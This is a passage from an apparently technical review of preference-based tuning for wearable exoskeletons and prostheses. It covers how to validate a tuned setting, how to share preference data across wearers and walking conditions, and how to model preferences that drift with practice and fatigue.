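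| Wins required | Wearer has no preference | Wearer prefers the setting 75% of the time | Wearer prefers the setting 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 6% | 32% | 66% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 24% | 59% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 4% | 37% | 81% |
| At least 10 of 12 | 2% | 39% | 89% |

Requiring five wins out of five reduces false passes but also rejects more settings that the wearer likes. Allowing one loss in eight gives fewer false passes and fewer false rejections than requiring four wins out of four. A setting that the wearer prefers 75% of the time would still usually fail any of these tests, so a failed test does not show that the wearer dislikes the setting.

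Asking the same people more questions reveals little about how well a method works for others. The 150 comparisons in the PbBO trial give a fairly precise result for five people. But even if the method worked for all five, it could fail for up to 45% of the population they came from, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Researchers can also test a model on answers they kept out of its training, which requires no separate validation session. Baek and colleagues did this with their ankle data. After five settings at each walking speed, their model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 44%, compared with 33% if all three possible answers were equally likely. That improvement is modest, but a model can find a good setting without predicting every comparison correctly, so this check does not replace a direct test of the chosen setting.

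### Harder opponents

Beating a random setting is a fairly easy test. If every answer in the PbBO trial were right, a 90.7% win rate would mean the chosen profile was better than about 91% of the random ones. Among a million possible settings, 93,000 could still be better than the chosen one. Mistaken answers probably lowered the win rate, so the profile's true rank may be higher. The random profiles also roughly followed the natural pattern of hip torque, which made them a stronger comparison than arbitrary curves. But a standard profile based on other people's settings might have beaten them just as often.

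A good default is a better comparison than random settings because the wearer could use it without any tuning. Welker and colleagues could tell that their comfort experiment had failed because the final test compared the tuned setting with a generic prosthesis setting and the search's starting setting, and the participant liked the starting setting best. A comparison with random settings might have missed this failure, since all three could have beaten most random settings.

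Ramella and colleagues could have compared each participant's chosen profile with a suitable default, the standard profile, which everyone had already walked with for ten minutes. This would have shown whether the 12 queries had improved on it. The final profiles all differed from the standard one, but this does not mean that people liked them better.

The wearer may also prefer the chosen setting partly because of practice. By the end of learning, the wearer has walked with many gaits like it, while the random gait it is compared with is often completely new. Giving the wearer time with the default first would make the comparison fairer.

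Comparing the chosen setting with slightly altered versions tests whether the algorithm found the right values or only the right region. Ramella and colleagues, however, made changes that were large relative to the range they had searched. They altered peak torque by 2 newton-metres when the search range spanned 3, and timings by 7% of the gait cycle when each search range spanned 10%. Some altered profiles could therefore have lain outside the range that people had tried, which would have made them easier for the chosen setting to beat.

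Four people failed to confirm their chosen rise times despite these large changes. Ramella and colleagues suggest that rise time matters less once the size and timing of the peak are right. Twelve answers may also have been too few to learn the preferred rise time. Repeating the comparison would help distinguish these explanations, because a person who does not care about rise time should choose each version about equally often, while someone with the wrong rise time should keep choosing the altered one.

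Changing several parameters at once also makes sense. Schäfer and colleagues expect this to have larger effects than the single-parameter changes in their energy tests.

None of the four trials had people compare their own setting with one that the same algorithm chose for somebody else after the same number of queries. This comparison would test whether personalization itself is useful. If people liked each other's settings just as much, the algorithm would have found something generally comfortable without learning much about individuals.

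### One person against the group

Tucker and colleagues looked for a physical rule that would explain the preferences in the LineCoSpar trial. A walker in a statically stable gait could stop partway through a step without falling, because the body's weight stays above the supporting foot. In a more dynamic gait, the body moves past the foot, and the walker would fall without the next step.

The team fitted a formula to five people's validation answers, used it to predict the sixth person's, and repeated this for each participant. The formula gave most weight to how close the swinging foot was to its next landing point, a term that favours dynamic gaits. The team also tested a simple static rule, which favours gaits that keep the body's centre of mass close to the point where the foot presses on the ground. The table gives the percentage of preferences that the formula and the static rule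 each predicted correctly.

| Participant | Formula fitted to the other five people | Static rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 75% |

For participant 5, the group's formula was wrong seven times out of eight, while the static rule was always right. An engineer designing gaits to suit the group would usually have chosen the wrong one for this person. LineCoSpar used only this participant's answers, and the gait it chose won all four validation comparisons.

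The contrast between participant 5 and the group is not clear-cut. Judging by the percentages, there were only about eight comparisons per person, and the two rules often made the same prediction. Participants 5 and 6 also ended up with fairly similar gaits, even though the group's formula worked well for participant 6. Some of the difference may come from the random gaits each person tried. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a rule that works for most people works for everyone.

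Participant 4 preferred LineCoSpar's chosen gait in only one of four comparisons, yet the formula fitted to other people predicted 75% of Participant 4's preferences. A personal model can be worse than a group rule when it has learned the wrong thing from a few answers, so it makes sense to test both.

### Young, healthy and tested once

The four trials included 22 people, all healthy or without disabilities, and the two hip exoskeleton trials recruited mostly people in their twenties. None had paraplegia, which is a particular problem for Atalante because Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Patients may also tire sooner, which would leave less time to learn their preferences and check the results.

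The trials also covered a narrow range of conditions. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists five preference-based exoskeleton studies, none with more than six parameters, and notes that the methods remain limited to specific conditions such as fixed walking speeds. The PbBO trial included an outdoor walk, but the researchers used it to measure the effects of the assistance and did not ask people again which profile they preferred.

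None of the four teams reported retesting people on another day to see whether they still preferred the chosen setting. Ramella and colleagues held two sessions, but all the comparisons took place in the second. The PbBO team ran its search twice at each speed, which could have shown whether one person's results were repeatable. But the paper averages the tuned parameters across runs and does not report how closely the runs agreed.

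A favourite setting that lasts only an hour may still be useful for a short rehabilitation session, but someone who will wear a device every day needs better evidence that their preference will last.

### A procedure for checking a setting

A practitioner could check a newly tuned setting with 12 comparisons. At 50 seconds per comparison, this would take ten minutes of walking.

1. **Choose the opponent before tuning starts.** The best choice is usually an average of settings that suited earlier users. Let the wearer practise with it for about ten minutes, so that the tuned setting does not win just because it is familiar.

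2. **Hide the settings.** Let a computer choose the order and label the options A and B. The person asking the questions should not know which is which either, since their tone could influence the answer.

3. **Compare the tuned setting with the default eight times.** Present the tuned setting first in four comparisons and second in the other four, and use fresh walks each time. Ask which setting the wearer prefers and whether they would be happy to keep using it.

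4. **Repeat two pairs from the learning phase.** Mix them in with the other comparisons and reverse their original order. Two repeats say little about one person, but repeats from many wearers can show how noisy the answers are.

5. **Include two pairs of identical settings.** Over many wearers, these pairs will reveal whether people tend to favour the first or second option when there is no difference to feel.

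6. **Finish with a longer walk.** Give the winning setting about ten minutes, to catch problems that short trials miss.

7. **Repeat the eight comparisons on another day.** Do this before any retuning and at a similar level of fatigue. For a device that someone will use all day, test it again when they are tired.

The repeated pairs can also provide a better noise level for the preference model. If each answer is right with probability p, and all pairs are equally difficult, two answers to the same pair agree with probability:

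a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, on the assumption that people do better than chance, gives:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If 80% of repeated answers agree, for example, each answer is right about 89% of the time. If only 62.5% agree, each is right 75% of the time. A practitioner could use this estimate to correct a model that gives people's answers too much or too little weight.

Patients who cannot manage 12 comparisons should spend their walking time on the default, with perhaps four comparisons in each of two sessions. The repeated and identical pairs can be reserved for people who tire less easily.

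The required number of wins depends on the decision. A researcher who wants to claim that a wearer prefers the tuned setting could require at least seven wins out of eight. A practitioner choosing between two safe settings can go with the majority, because a mistake does little harm and the wearer can switch back. If the result is a tie, the default is a sensible choice unless a body measurement gives a reason to prefer the tuned setting.

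## Reusing data from other people and other conditions

The searches in those trials began with no information about what anyone else had preferred. A laboratory that has already tuned an exoskeleton for 20 people could use their answers as a starting point for the next wearer's search. A wearer's answers at a slow walk could also help with tuning for a fast one. Reusing answers requires no extra walking, but it can make the algorithm's predictions less accurate if the new person or condition is too different from the old ones. Researchers call this negative transfer.

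### A head start from earlier wearers

In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Ung Hee Lee and colleagues tuned all four parameters of the ankle's torque profile, with a head start from the University of Michigan's earlier touch-screen experiment. The search works like this:

1. An evolutionary algorithm generates variations on settings that earlier wearers preferred.
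2. A neural network trained on the earlier wearers' preferences ranks these candidates.
3. The wearer tries a highly ranked candidate and the setting they chose last time, and must pick one.
4. The algorithm generates new candidates from the wearer's choice, and the cycle repeats.

The algorithm can generate many candidates, and the network filters them so that the wearer only has to walk with the most promising ones.

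The published data cover 13 people, who each did the procedure three times at a fixed walking speed. (The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* gives the number as 14.) Each search had a limit of 50 choices, and people's preferred settings stabilized after an average of 43 (standard deviation 7). The wearers then compared their final setting with ten random but plausible ones and preferred their own 88% of the time.

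That is a good result, but random settings are easy to beat. A more informative comparison would be with the setting that the network ranked highest before the wearer answered any queries. If that setting also won 88% of its comparisons with random ones, the 43 queries might have added very little.

### Why did it take 43 queries?

Some methods that start without data from other people or conditions used fewer queries than some that reuse such data, even though reuse should reduce the number needed. Ramella and colleagues used 12 comparisons, and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* used 20.

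These numbers are not really comparable. The researchers fixed 12 and 20 in advance, so the learning phase would have ended there even if the wearer's favourite was still changing. Lee's 43 is an estimate of when the favourite stopped changing.

Waiting for a stable favourite can take a long time even after the search has found a good setting. Suppose a search stops once the current favourite has won five comparisons in a row. This is a made-up rule, not Lee's. If the favourite wins each comparison with probability p, the expected number of comparisons is:

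N = (1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p) · p⁵)

This gives about 7 comparisons if p is 90%, 13 if it is 75% and 62 if it is 50%. As the search improves, the new candidates become nearly as good as the favourite, so p falls towards 50%. A wearer could therefore have an excellent setting after 20 queries and keep switching between equally good ones for another 20.

The earlier data also provided no direct evidence about preferences for rise and fall times, because the touch screen had controlled only the size and timing of the torque. The new wearers had to supply that information.

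Lee's evolutionary search may also have used less of the information in each answer than a Gaussian process would, because an answer mainly determines where the next variations start.

Researchers could test whether pretraining saves queries by running the same search with and without it on the same people. They would save each person's favourite after 10, 20, 30 and 40 queries and later compare these favourites with a good default. Until someone does this, the 43 queries are weak evidence against pretraining, and the 88% is weak evidence for it.

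*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* starts without earlier data, partly because collecting preferences from many people is expensive and often infeasible in rehabilitation. This is a strong objection to reusing data if researchers have to collect it specially, but a much weaker one if the data already exist, as they did for Lee's team.

### Learning to read the wearer's movements

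Earlier wearers can also provide data other than their favourite settings. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, used laboratory data to learn how a person's ankle movements relate to the energy they use. A new wearer's movements could then replace the breathing mask used to measure that energy.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which ten people had walked with about 3,600 ankle settings. For each setting, the team combined 30 values for the ankle's angle over the gait cycle, 30 for its velocity and the four torque parameters into a list of 64 numbers, v. They then trained a logistic model to judge which of two settings, i or j, saved more energy:

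P(i saves more than j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (vᵢ − vⱼ)))

Here w is a list of 64 weights learned from the laboratory data. To rank a batch of settings, the model compares every pair and adds up each setting's probabilities of beating the others. If A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with probability 0.9, the scores are 1.8 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.2 for C. CMA-ES, the algorithm from the early breathing experiments, needs only this ranking to choose the next batch.

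Nine people tested the method on a treadmill. It needed thirty seconds per setting, compared with two minutes for breathing measurements, so trying 64 settings took 32 minutes instead of 128. The method and tuning from breathing measurements found similar settings and saved similar amounts of energy. Both saved more energy than a generic setting averaged from earlier participants.

Ten people then tuned a portable exoskeleton during an hour of walking outdoors, in short bouts at different speeds. In a later test, they walked 9% faster than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance. The personal settings gave about twice the benefit of generic ones that also adapted to speed. But the generic settings came from treadmill walking, and people's tuned torques were stronger outdoors. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that an average of the outdoor settings might have worked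 better than the generic ones, so personalization may account for only part of the difference.

The model could personalize settings because its input included the new wearer's movements. Peak time accounted for about 60% of the model's output and favoured a later peak for every wearer. Ankle movements accounted for about a third, and these depend on how each person responds to the device.

The training data represent about 120 hours of walking, at two minutes per setting. Each new wearer saves 96 minutes compared with tuning based on breath measurements, so a laboratory collecting the data from scratch would need 75 wearers to recover the time.

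This method optimizes energy use, not preference. Only six of the ten outdoor participants said they would choose the exoskeleton over normal shoes if they walked the course again.

### Can movement reveal preference?

In the patent application *Predicting User Preference With Ai*, Rouse, Lee and Shetty (2022) tried to predict preference from movement. Seven prosthesis users chose an ankle stiffness with a dial, then walked at five stiffnesses from 70% to 130% of their favourite. The models' task was to estimate the current stiffness, as a percentage of that person's favourite, from a single stride. A model that could do this for a new user would make the dial unnecessary. If the ankle were at 115% of the favourite, for example, the prosthesis could calculate how much to soften it.

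When trained only on data from other people, the models had a typical error of 23.1 percentage points. This is no better than ignoring the stride and always answering "100%", which gives a typical error of √450, or 21.2 points, if the five stiffnesses appear equally often. The best model did slightly better than that baseline, at 19.7 points.

Including some of the user's own strides in the training data cut the average error to 7.6 points. But someone had to measure the user's preference before labelling those strides, and the test strides came from the same walking sessions. The low error therefore shows that a model can recognize strides from sessions it was trained on, but not that it can predict an unknown preference.

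Slade's model may have worked better because it had far more settings to learn from, or because movement is more closely related to energy use than to preference. Either way, these results give little reason to expect that sensors can replace asking a new user what they like.

### Sharing between conditions

Reusing data from the same person avoids differences in taste between people. The simplest way to do this is to tune a device at a few speeds and interpolate between the results, as Slade did with an exoskeleton, but this still requires a full search at each of those speeds.

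Baek, Park and Kim's method, context-continuous preference learning, shares the individual answers instead. It assumes that a person's preferences change gradually with a condition such as walking speed. The kernel for two settings, x and x′, in conditions c and c′ is:

k((x, c), (x′, c′)) = s² · kₓ(x, x′) · k_c(c, c′)

kₓ measures how similar the settings are, as in the standard model, and k_c does the same for conditions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Because the formula multiplies them, an answer has a strong influence only on similar settings in similar conditions.

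In the ankle experiment, people walked at 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 metres per second. With the length scale that Baek and colleagues chose for speed, k_c is 0.61 for neighbouring speeds and 0.14 for the slowest and fastest. In the earlier worked example, one answer raised setting A's expected utility by 0.40. With this kernel, the same answer would raise A's expected utility by 0.24 at a neighbouring speed and by 0.05 two speeds away.

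The team compared this shared model with two alternatives. Separate models each use only the answers from one condition, which is equivalent to setting k_c to 0 whenever the conditions differ. A pooled model ignores the conditions, so k_c is always 1 and the model recommends the same setting at every speed.

Six people tried 101 ankle settings at each speed. Six people, including three from the ankle experiment, tried 26 elbow settings in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. For each person in each condition, the researchers used all the answers to build a reference map of preferences. They then gave each model only five trials per condition and measured how closely its map correlated with the reference.

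| Device | Separate models | Pooled model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.720 |
| Elbow | 0.476 | 0.392 | 0.526 |

Separate models would have needed about 7.9 trials per condition for the ankle and 6.0 for the elbow to match the shared model, so sharing saved about 37% and 17% of the trials, respectively. For the ankle, that means 15 trials over the three walking speeds instead of about 24.

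The shared model's benefit shrank as people gave more answers. For the elbow, it did worse than separate models after 16 trials per condition. This comparison somewhat favored the separate models, because the reference maps also came from separate models and 20 trials made up most of the elbow data used for each map.

Predicting answers not used to fit the models is a better test, and the gains on it were small. With five trials per condition, sharing raised the typical probability the model assigned to a person's actual answer from 43% to 44% for the ankle and from 36% to 37% for the elbow. The pooled model was slightly better still for the elbow.

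The human analysis was also retrospective. The researchers had chosen the settings without using people's answers, and they ran all three models on the same recorded data. Nobody has yet walked with a setting that the shared model chose, so the reduction in trials is an estimate of what might happen in a live session.

### When borrowing hurts

Baek and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when preferences in different conditions have little in common. They mixed utilities that changed smoothly between conditions with utilities generated independently for each condition. The table compares the shared model with separate models, with results averaged over sessions of 5 to 50 trials per condition. Utility ranges from 0 to 1.

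| Smoothly changing part | Change in map's correlation with the truth | Change in utility of recommended setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.123 | −0.034 |
| Half | 0.000 | +0.034 |
| All | +0.122 | +0.129 |

When the conditions were unrelated, sharing data made the map much worse but the recommended setting only slightly worse. With an even mix, sharing improved the recommended setting but not the map.

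If the aim is just to find a good setting, sharing data between conditions is a reasonable choice. In these simulations, the gain from sharing when preferences changed smoothly was almost four times the loss when they were unrelated. If those were the only two possibilities, sharing would help on average as long as the chance of smooth change was above about 21%.

The human data suggest that preferences change fairly smoothly across conditions. Each person's reference maps tended to be more similar for closer conditions, although the trend was almost flat for one elbow participant. At faster walking speeds, people generally preferred stronger torque with an earlier peak, a shift that a pooled model would miss.

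### The atypical wearer

Using other people's data to learn one person's preferences requires a model of how much people differ. *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, 2009) used a hierarchical model in which each person's utilities vary around a group pattern. The model improved predictions of how people with normal and impaired hearing judged sound quality. *Efficiently Learning the Preferences of People* (Birlutiu, 2013) also used other people's data to choose the questions. This can save time because a new user's choice between two options is usually more informative when earlier users disagreed about them than when everyone agreed.

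Group data help most people at the expense of a few. Suppose earlier wearers' favourite times for the ankle push average 52% of the gait cycle, with a standard deviation τ of 2 points. A new wearer sets the time with a dial on n occasions, and each choice has a random error with standard deviation σ of 4 points. The standard way to combine the two sources is:

estimate = w · (group average) + (1 − w) · (wearer's average)

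w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²)

The group's weight w falls as the wearer makes more choices. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points of the gait cycle, for a wearer whose favourite is 52% and for an atypical wearer whose favourite is 44%.

| Choices by the wearer | Either wearer, no group data | Typical wearer, with group data | Atypical wearer, with group data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
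| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

After four choices, the group data halve the typical wearer's error and double the atypical wearer's. In general, they increase the expected error for anyone whose favourite is further from the group average than:

√(2τ² + σ²/n)

With four choices, this distance is about 3.5 points. If favourites follow a normal distribution with the assumed spread, about 8% of them lie beyond it. The proportion will be higher if the earlier wearers were unusually alike. For example, data from healthy people in their twenties could make τ far too small for a group of stroke patients.

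The harm can last much longer if group data also determine which settings the wearer tries. A network that gives early pushes low scores may never offer one to someone who would love it. That person would keep choosing the better of two late pushes and eventually settle on one, which might still beat most random settings. This could easily have happened to the participant in the LineCoSpar trial whose preferences contradicted the group's formula. A reward model that scores a chatbot's answers by most people's tastes could fail an unusual user in the same way.

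As a safeguard, the algorithm can reserve some queries, perhaps one in five, for safe settings that rank poorly in the group data. It can also reduce the group's influence if the group data predict the wearer's answers badly. Suppose it starts with an 80% weight on a group model that gives each of its predictions a 75% chance of being right, and a 20% weight on a model that treats every answer as a coin toss. If the group model predicts six of the first eight answers correctly, Bayes' rule raises its weight to 92%. If it predicts only three, its weight falls to 30%, and the algorithm should rely mainly on the wearer's own answers.

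### When to share

When one person uses a device in several conditions, sharing data between them makes sense if the conditions lie on a scale, such as speed or load, and each has only a few answers. The model should still allow a different favourite in each condition. Walking and climbing stairs are different activities, so it is safer to model them separately until the person's answers show that preferences in one predict preferences in the other. Once a condition has 15 or 20 answers of its own, data from other conditions helps much less.

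Data from other people are most useful for choosing a new person's starting setting and first few questions. They should come from the same device and task, and from people with similar impairments. In the comfort experiment by Welker and colleagues, a generic setting based on average timings from ankle exoskeletons did worse than the search's starting point. Only one person took part, but an artificial ankle differs enough from an assisted natural one that a mismatch is not surprising.

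Data from earlier wearers can help even when their experience with the device differs from the new wearer's. Baek and colleagues cite a study in which search histories from experienced wearers sped up tuning for inexperienced ones. Height and weight are a poor basis for matching wearers, since neither affected preferred settings in the University of Michigan experiment. The new wearer's first few answers are probably a better basis, especially answers to questions on which earlier wearers disagreed.

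## Telling change from noise and retuning over time

A wearer's own earlier answers can also become a poor guide, because people change as they use a device. Someone who liked a gentle push in the first hour may want a stronger one a month later. Researchers call this kind of change drift. It is hard to spot because noisy answers vary even when the preference stays the same.

### How closely people repeat themselves

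*The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022) measured this noise in the University of Michigan's touch-screen experiment. Twelve newcomers and 12 people who knew about the technology each searched for their preferred setting several times. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), the researchers moved and rotated the hidden controls each time, so people could not find their old setting by touching the same place.

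People's preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres for the peak torque and from 54.1% to 59.2% of the gait cycle for its timing. When the same person repeated the search, guided only by their own sensations, their choices had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres and 1.5% of the gait cycle.

The evidence that preferences differ between people is stronger for torque than for timing. The range of preferred torques was almost seven times the typical standard deviation for torque, while the range of preferred timings was only about three and a half times the typical standard deviation for timing. Much of the variation in preferred timing could be noise.

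The newcomers' preferences also drifted toward stronger torque as the experiment went on, and the knowledgeable group preferred more torque than the newcomers did. Practice may not explain both results. The University of Michigan described the knowledgeable group as already experienced, but Exoskeleton Report says it included people who had only heard of exoskeletons. Knowing what the device is for may make someone more willing to accept a strong push, even without practice.

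### A test for drift

If each reading has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. For torque, this is 1.41 × 1.7, or 2.4 newton-metres. Two readings from someone whose preference has not changed will therefore differ by less than 1.96 × 2.4 ≈ 4.7 newton-metres 95% of the time. A wearer who chose 12 newton-metres last month and 15 today may still have the same preference.

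Averaging several readings makes the test more sensitive. With n readings before and n after, the threshold is:

threshold = 1.96 · σ · √(2/n)

| Readings on each side | Torque threshold | Timing threshold | Time for each set of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 newton-metres | 4.2% of the gait cycle | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 3.3 newton-metres | 2.9% | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 newton-metres | 2.1% | 7 minutes |
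| 8 | 1.7 newton-metres | 1.5% | 14 minutes |

Four readings on each side halve the threshold and take only seven minutes each time, at about 105 seconds per search. But if the preference has moved by exactly the threshold, the test will detect the change only about half the time. With four readings, a change needs to be about 3.4 newton-metres to have an 80% chance of detection.

The thresholds account only for variation between trials. A person may also have a good or bad day, or fasten the straps differently, which would affect every reading in that session. If this day-to-day variation had a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre, the threshold for four readings in one session would be 3.6 newton-metres instead of 2.4. Taking each reading on a different day would lower it to 2.7.

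Measuring each wearer's own noise is also better than relying on the average of 1.7. Ingraham and colleagues found that the newcomers chose their torque more consistently at faster walking speeds, so the noise can depend on the task as well as the person. Frequent testing can also cause false alarms. A clinic that tests an unchanged wearer every week for ten weeks has up to a 40% chance of at least one. One remedy is to retune only after two alarms in a row.

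### How much practice changes

The best evidence on how people change comes from Poggensee and Collins, who trained 15 newcomers to walk with ankle exoskeletons over five days. Each training day began with 72 minutes of walking. One group walked with a common setting throughout. The other two groups tried a new setting every two minutes while an algorithm searched for the one that used the least energy. In one of these groups, the search continued from day to day and gradually narrowed, while in the other it restarted each day, so the settings kept varying widely.

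The researchers regularly returned the device to the common setting and measured energy use. The device was then behaving the same way each time, so any lasting improvement came from the person. They fitted a curve to these measurements:

E(t) = a + b · e^(−ωt)

Here t is the time spent walking with assistance, a is the energy use the person approaches with practice, b is the extra energy a beginner uses, and ω is the speed of learning. The researchers counted people as experts once the curve was within 5% of a. Across all 15 participants, this took about 109 minutes.

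| Training | Estimated time to level off | Energy saved at the common setting after training |
|---|---|---|
| Common setting throughout | 218 minutes | 28% |
| Varied settings that gradually narrowed | 131 minutes | 31% |
| Widely varied settings every day | 81 minutes | 18% |

The savings are relative to wearing the exoskeleton at zero torque. The third group levelled off soonest, at 81 minutes, but its final performance was worse, so it did not master the exoskeleton faster. Poggensee and Collins suggest that these people may have settled on a cautious way of walking that worked tolerably with every setting. With only five people per group, the differences in learning time are rough estimates.

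In the group whose search narrowed, training added about 21 percentage points to the energy savings and customization added about 9. The estimates of a half and a quarter come from these figures.

The customization share may be too high. The common setting came from pilot participants who had worn the exoskeleton for only two days, and its peak torque was 0.54 newton-metres per kilogram. The trained group's personal settings averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and their peak times were within 2% of a stride of one another. So the personal settings were fairly similar, and all of them may have beaten the common one partly because it suited beginners. An average of the trained walkers' settings would have been a fairer comparison.

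These results concern energy use, but opinions changed too. Many participants disliked the assistance at first and thought the common setting was too strong, but they became more comfortable with it. A preference search in the first hour might have led them to a weak setting that they would soon have outgrown.

Other devices may need much less practice. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, people using a powered hip exoskeleton adapted in less than five minutes and changed little during the rest of a 30-minute walk. The hip may be easier to learn, but in a short experiment a pause in learning can also look like the end of it.

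### Four kinds of change

When someone's answers change, the right response depends on the reason. They may have become more skilled or tired, moved to a new condition, or learned more about what they want.

| Kind of change | How it shows in the answers | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A trend that slows with practice and remains after rest | Energy use falls at a fixed setting |
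| Fatigue | A trend within each session that disappears after rest | Unassisted walking becomes harder too |
| New condition | A jump when the speed, load or footwear changes | The old preference returns with the old condition |
| Learning what they want | Scattered answers that become more consistent | Preference changes while performance at a fixed setting does not |

Skill affects gait as well as energy use. *Exploring effects of exoskeleton control parameters on human gait features* (2026) modelled the walking of ten new exoskeleton users over five days of training. Accounting for the training day and differences between individuals improved every model. A model that treats the first and fifth days as equivalent will therefore count some learning as noise.

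Practice can be mistaken for a preference for a particular setting. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2026) had ten people walk in a robot that moved their legs, using each of three gait patterns for two minutes. One pattern was predicted from the person's body and age, one was an average, and one was a random person's. The predicted pattern made no significant difference to overall comfort or naturalness. But people rated the third pattern they tried as 1.4 points more comfortable than the first on a seven-point scale, whichever pattern it was. They also rated their confidence in their rankings at around eight out of ten.

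The team had varied the order of the patterns, so it could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the pattern. If the personalized pattern had always come last, it would probably have looked like a success. A tuning algorithm inherently has this problem, because its best settings tend to come late in the session.

Fatigue can be just as hard to isolate. In the elbow experiment by Baek and colleagues, people generally preferred stronger and earlier assistance after 30 unassisted curls with a weight. But the team always tested the rested conditions first, to keep fatigue from carrying over. By the time people reached the most tiring conditions, they had already tried the device at least 78 times, so practice may explain part of the change. The researchers also counted curls rather than measuring how tired people were.

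Choe and colleagues took two precautions against this in a study of stroke patients. They measured each change in gait relative to the unassisted walk just before it, so the baseline shifted as a patient slowly tired. They also arranged the 25 settings in a grid and tested every ninth one, wrapping around at the end. This covered every setting once without the stimulation gradually becoming stronger or later, so growing fatigue or skill was less likely to look like a preference for one end of the range.

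**A new condition** is the easiest change to recognize if someone records the condition. Baek's participants walked at three speeds in random order, so practice is unlikely to explain why they preferred stronger and earlier torque at faster speeds. The old answers still apply when the wearer slows down, and a model that shares data across speeds and loads can use them for both the old and new conditions.

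**Learning what they want** is the least documented of the four. A newcomer may not know whether they value stability more than saving effort until they have felt a setting that trades one for the other. The rising torque in the Michigan experiment could reflect this or growing skill. Schäfer and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure energy use, so we can't tell whether people were benefiting more from the torque or just minding it less.

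### Practise before tuning

The simplest remedy is to let people practise before asking what they prefer. Answers collected during rapid learning soon become outdated, and each wearer can answer only a limited number of questions.

A fixed adaptation period won't suit every device. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* found no significant adaptation during 75 minutes with an unpowered back-support exoskeleton. Many manufacturers recommend building up use over several weeks, but the paper identifies only one recent study that bears on whether this works. Returning to one reference setting every 15 or 20 minutes is better, because it shows whether the wearer's performance with that setting or opinion of it is still changing.

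Suppose a beginner starts out using 30% more energy than they will after training, and takes 109 minutes to come within 5% of that level. They will still be using about 18% more after half an hour and 11% more after an hour, and many experiments end before then.

Practice should include a moderate variety of settings. In the training experiment, people who started with varied settings learned faster than those who had only one, and saved about as much energy in the end. Varied practice also lets people compare settings. The device should then spend more time near promising settings, because the group whose settings kept varying widely did worst.

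A practitioner can tune some parameters before others have settled. In the group whose search narrowed, the timings came close to their final values within two rounds, or 36 minutes. Peak torque was still rising after five days. On the fitted curve, it would level off after 106 rounds, or about 32 hours of walking, though that extrapolates far beyond the data. Still, the difference is clear enough to suggest tuning the timings early and revisiting peak torque later. The search was for low energy use, so preferences might settle in a different order.

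### Letting old answers fade

Preferences can keep changing after the initial practice. A model that gives every answer the same weight will then estimate what the wearer used to like, with little uncertainty. Discarding answers after a fixed age is a crude solution because an answer counts fully one day and not at all the next.

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, made the change gradual. They assumed that the utility function moves a little at each step:

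f(next) = √(1 − ε) · f(now) + √ε · g

Here g is a new random function, unrelated to the old one, and ε is the rate of drift. Preferences never change if ε is 0 and are completely redrawn at each step if ε is 1. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the spread of the utilities stays constant over time.

This is equivalent to adding time to the Gaussian process. The kernel for two settings, x and x′, at times t and t′ becomes:

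k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k(x, x′) · (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

The second factor gives older answers less influence. It works like the factor for walking speed in the method by Baek and colleagues, except that nobody can collect more answers from last month. The table shows the factor's value when each step is one day.

| Age of the answer | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 1 month (30 days) | 0.86 | 0.46 |
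| 3 months (90 days) | 0.64 | 0.10 |

In the earlier worked example, one answer raised the expected utility of setting A by 0.40. A month later, the same answer would raise it by 0.34 with the slower drift and by 0.19 with the faster drift. Uncertainty also grows back, and with the faster drift the standard deviation for A would rise from 0.92 to 0.98, close to the 1.00 it had before the wearer answered anything. The algorithm would therefore start to reconsider settings it had rejected. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that this kind of forgetting stops an algorithm from becoming permanently overconfident.

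Bogunovic and colleagues found that an algorithm that gradually forgot old data did better than one that erased its data at regular intervals, and both did much better than one that treated old and new data alike. They proved that if preferences drift at a constant rate, no algorithm can reduce its average loss per step to zero. A wearer whose preferences keep changing must either continue answering occasional questions or accept a slightly outdated setting.

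The tests of this method used numerical measurements, not comparisons from people wearing devices, and the method needs a value for ε, the assumed rate of change. A constant ε fits a learner badly, because skill changes quickly at first and slowly later. Counting hours of use instead of days would help, as would lowering ε with experience. The model also treats a newcomer as equally likely to want more or less torque next week, although both ankle studies suggest they will want more.

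If someone wants more help at the end of every afternoon because they are tired, the model should include the time since their last rest as a condition. If it instead adapts by forgetting older data, it will start each morning with the previous afternoon's preferences and have to correct them again.

### When to retune

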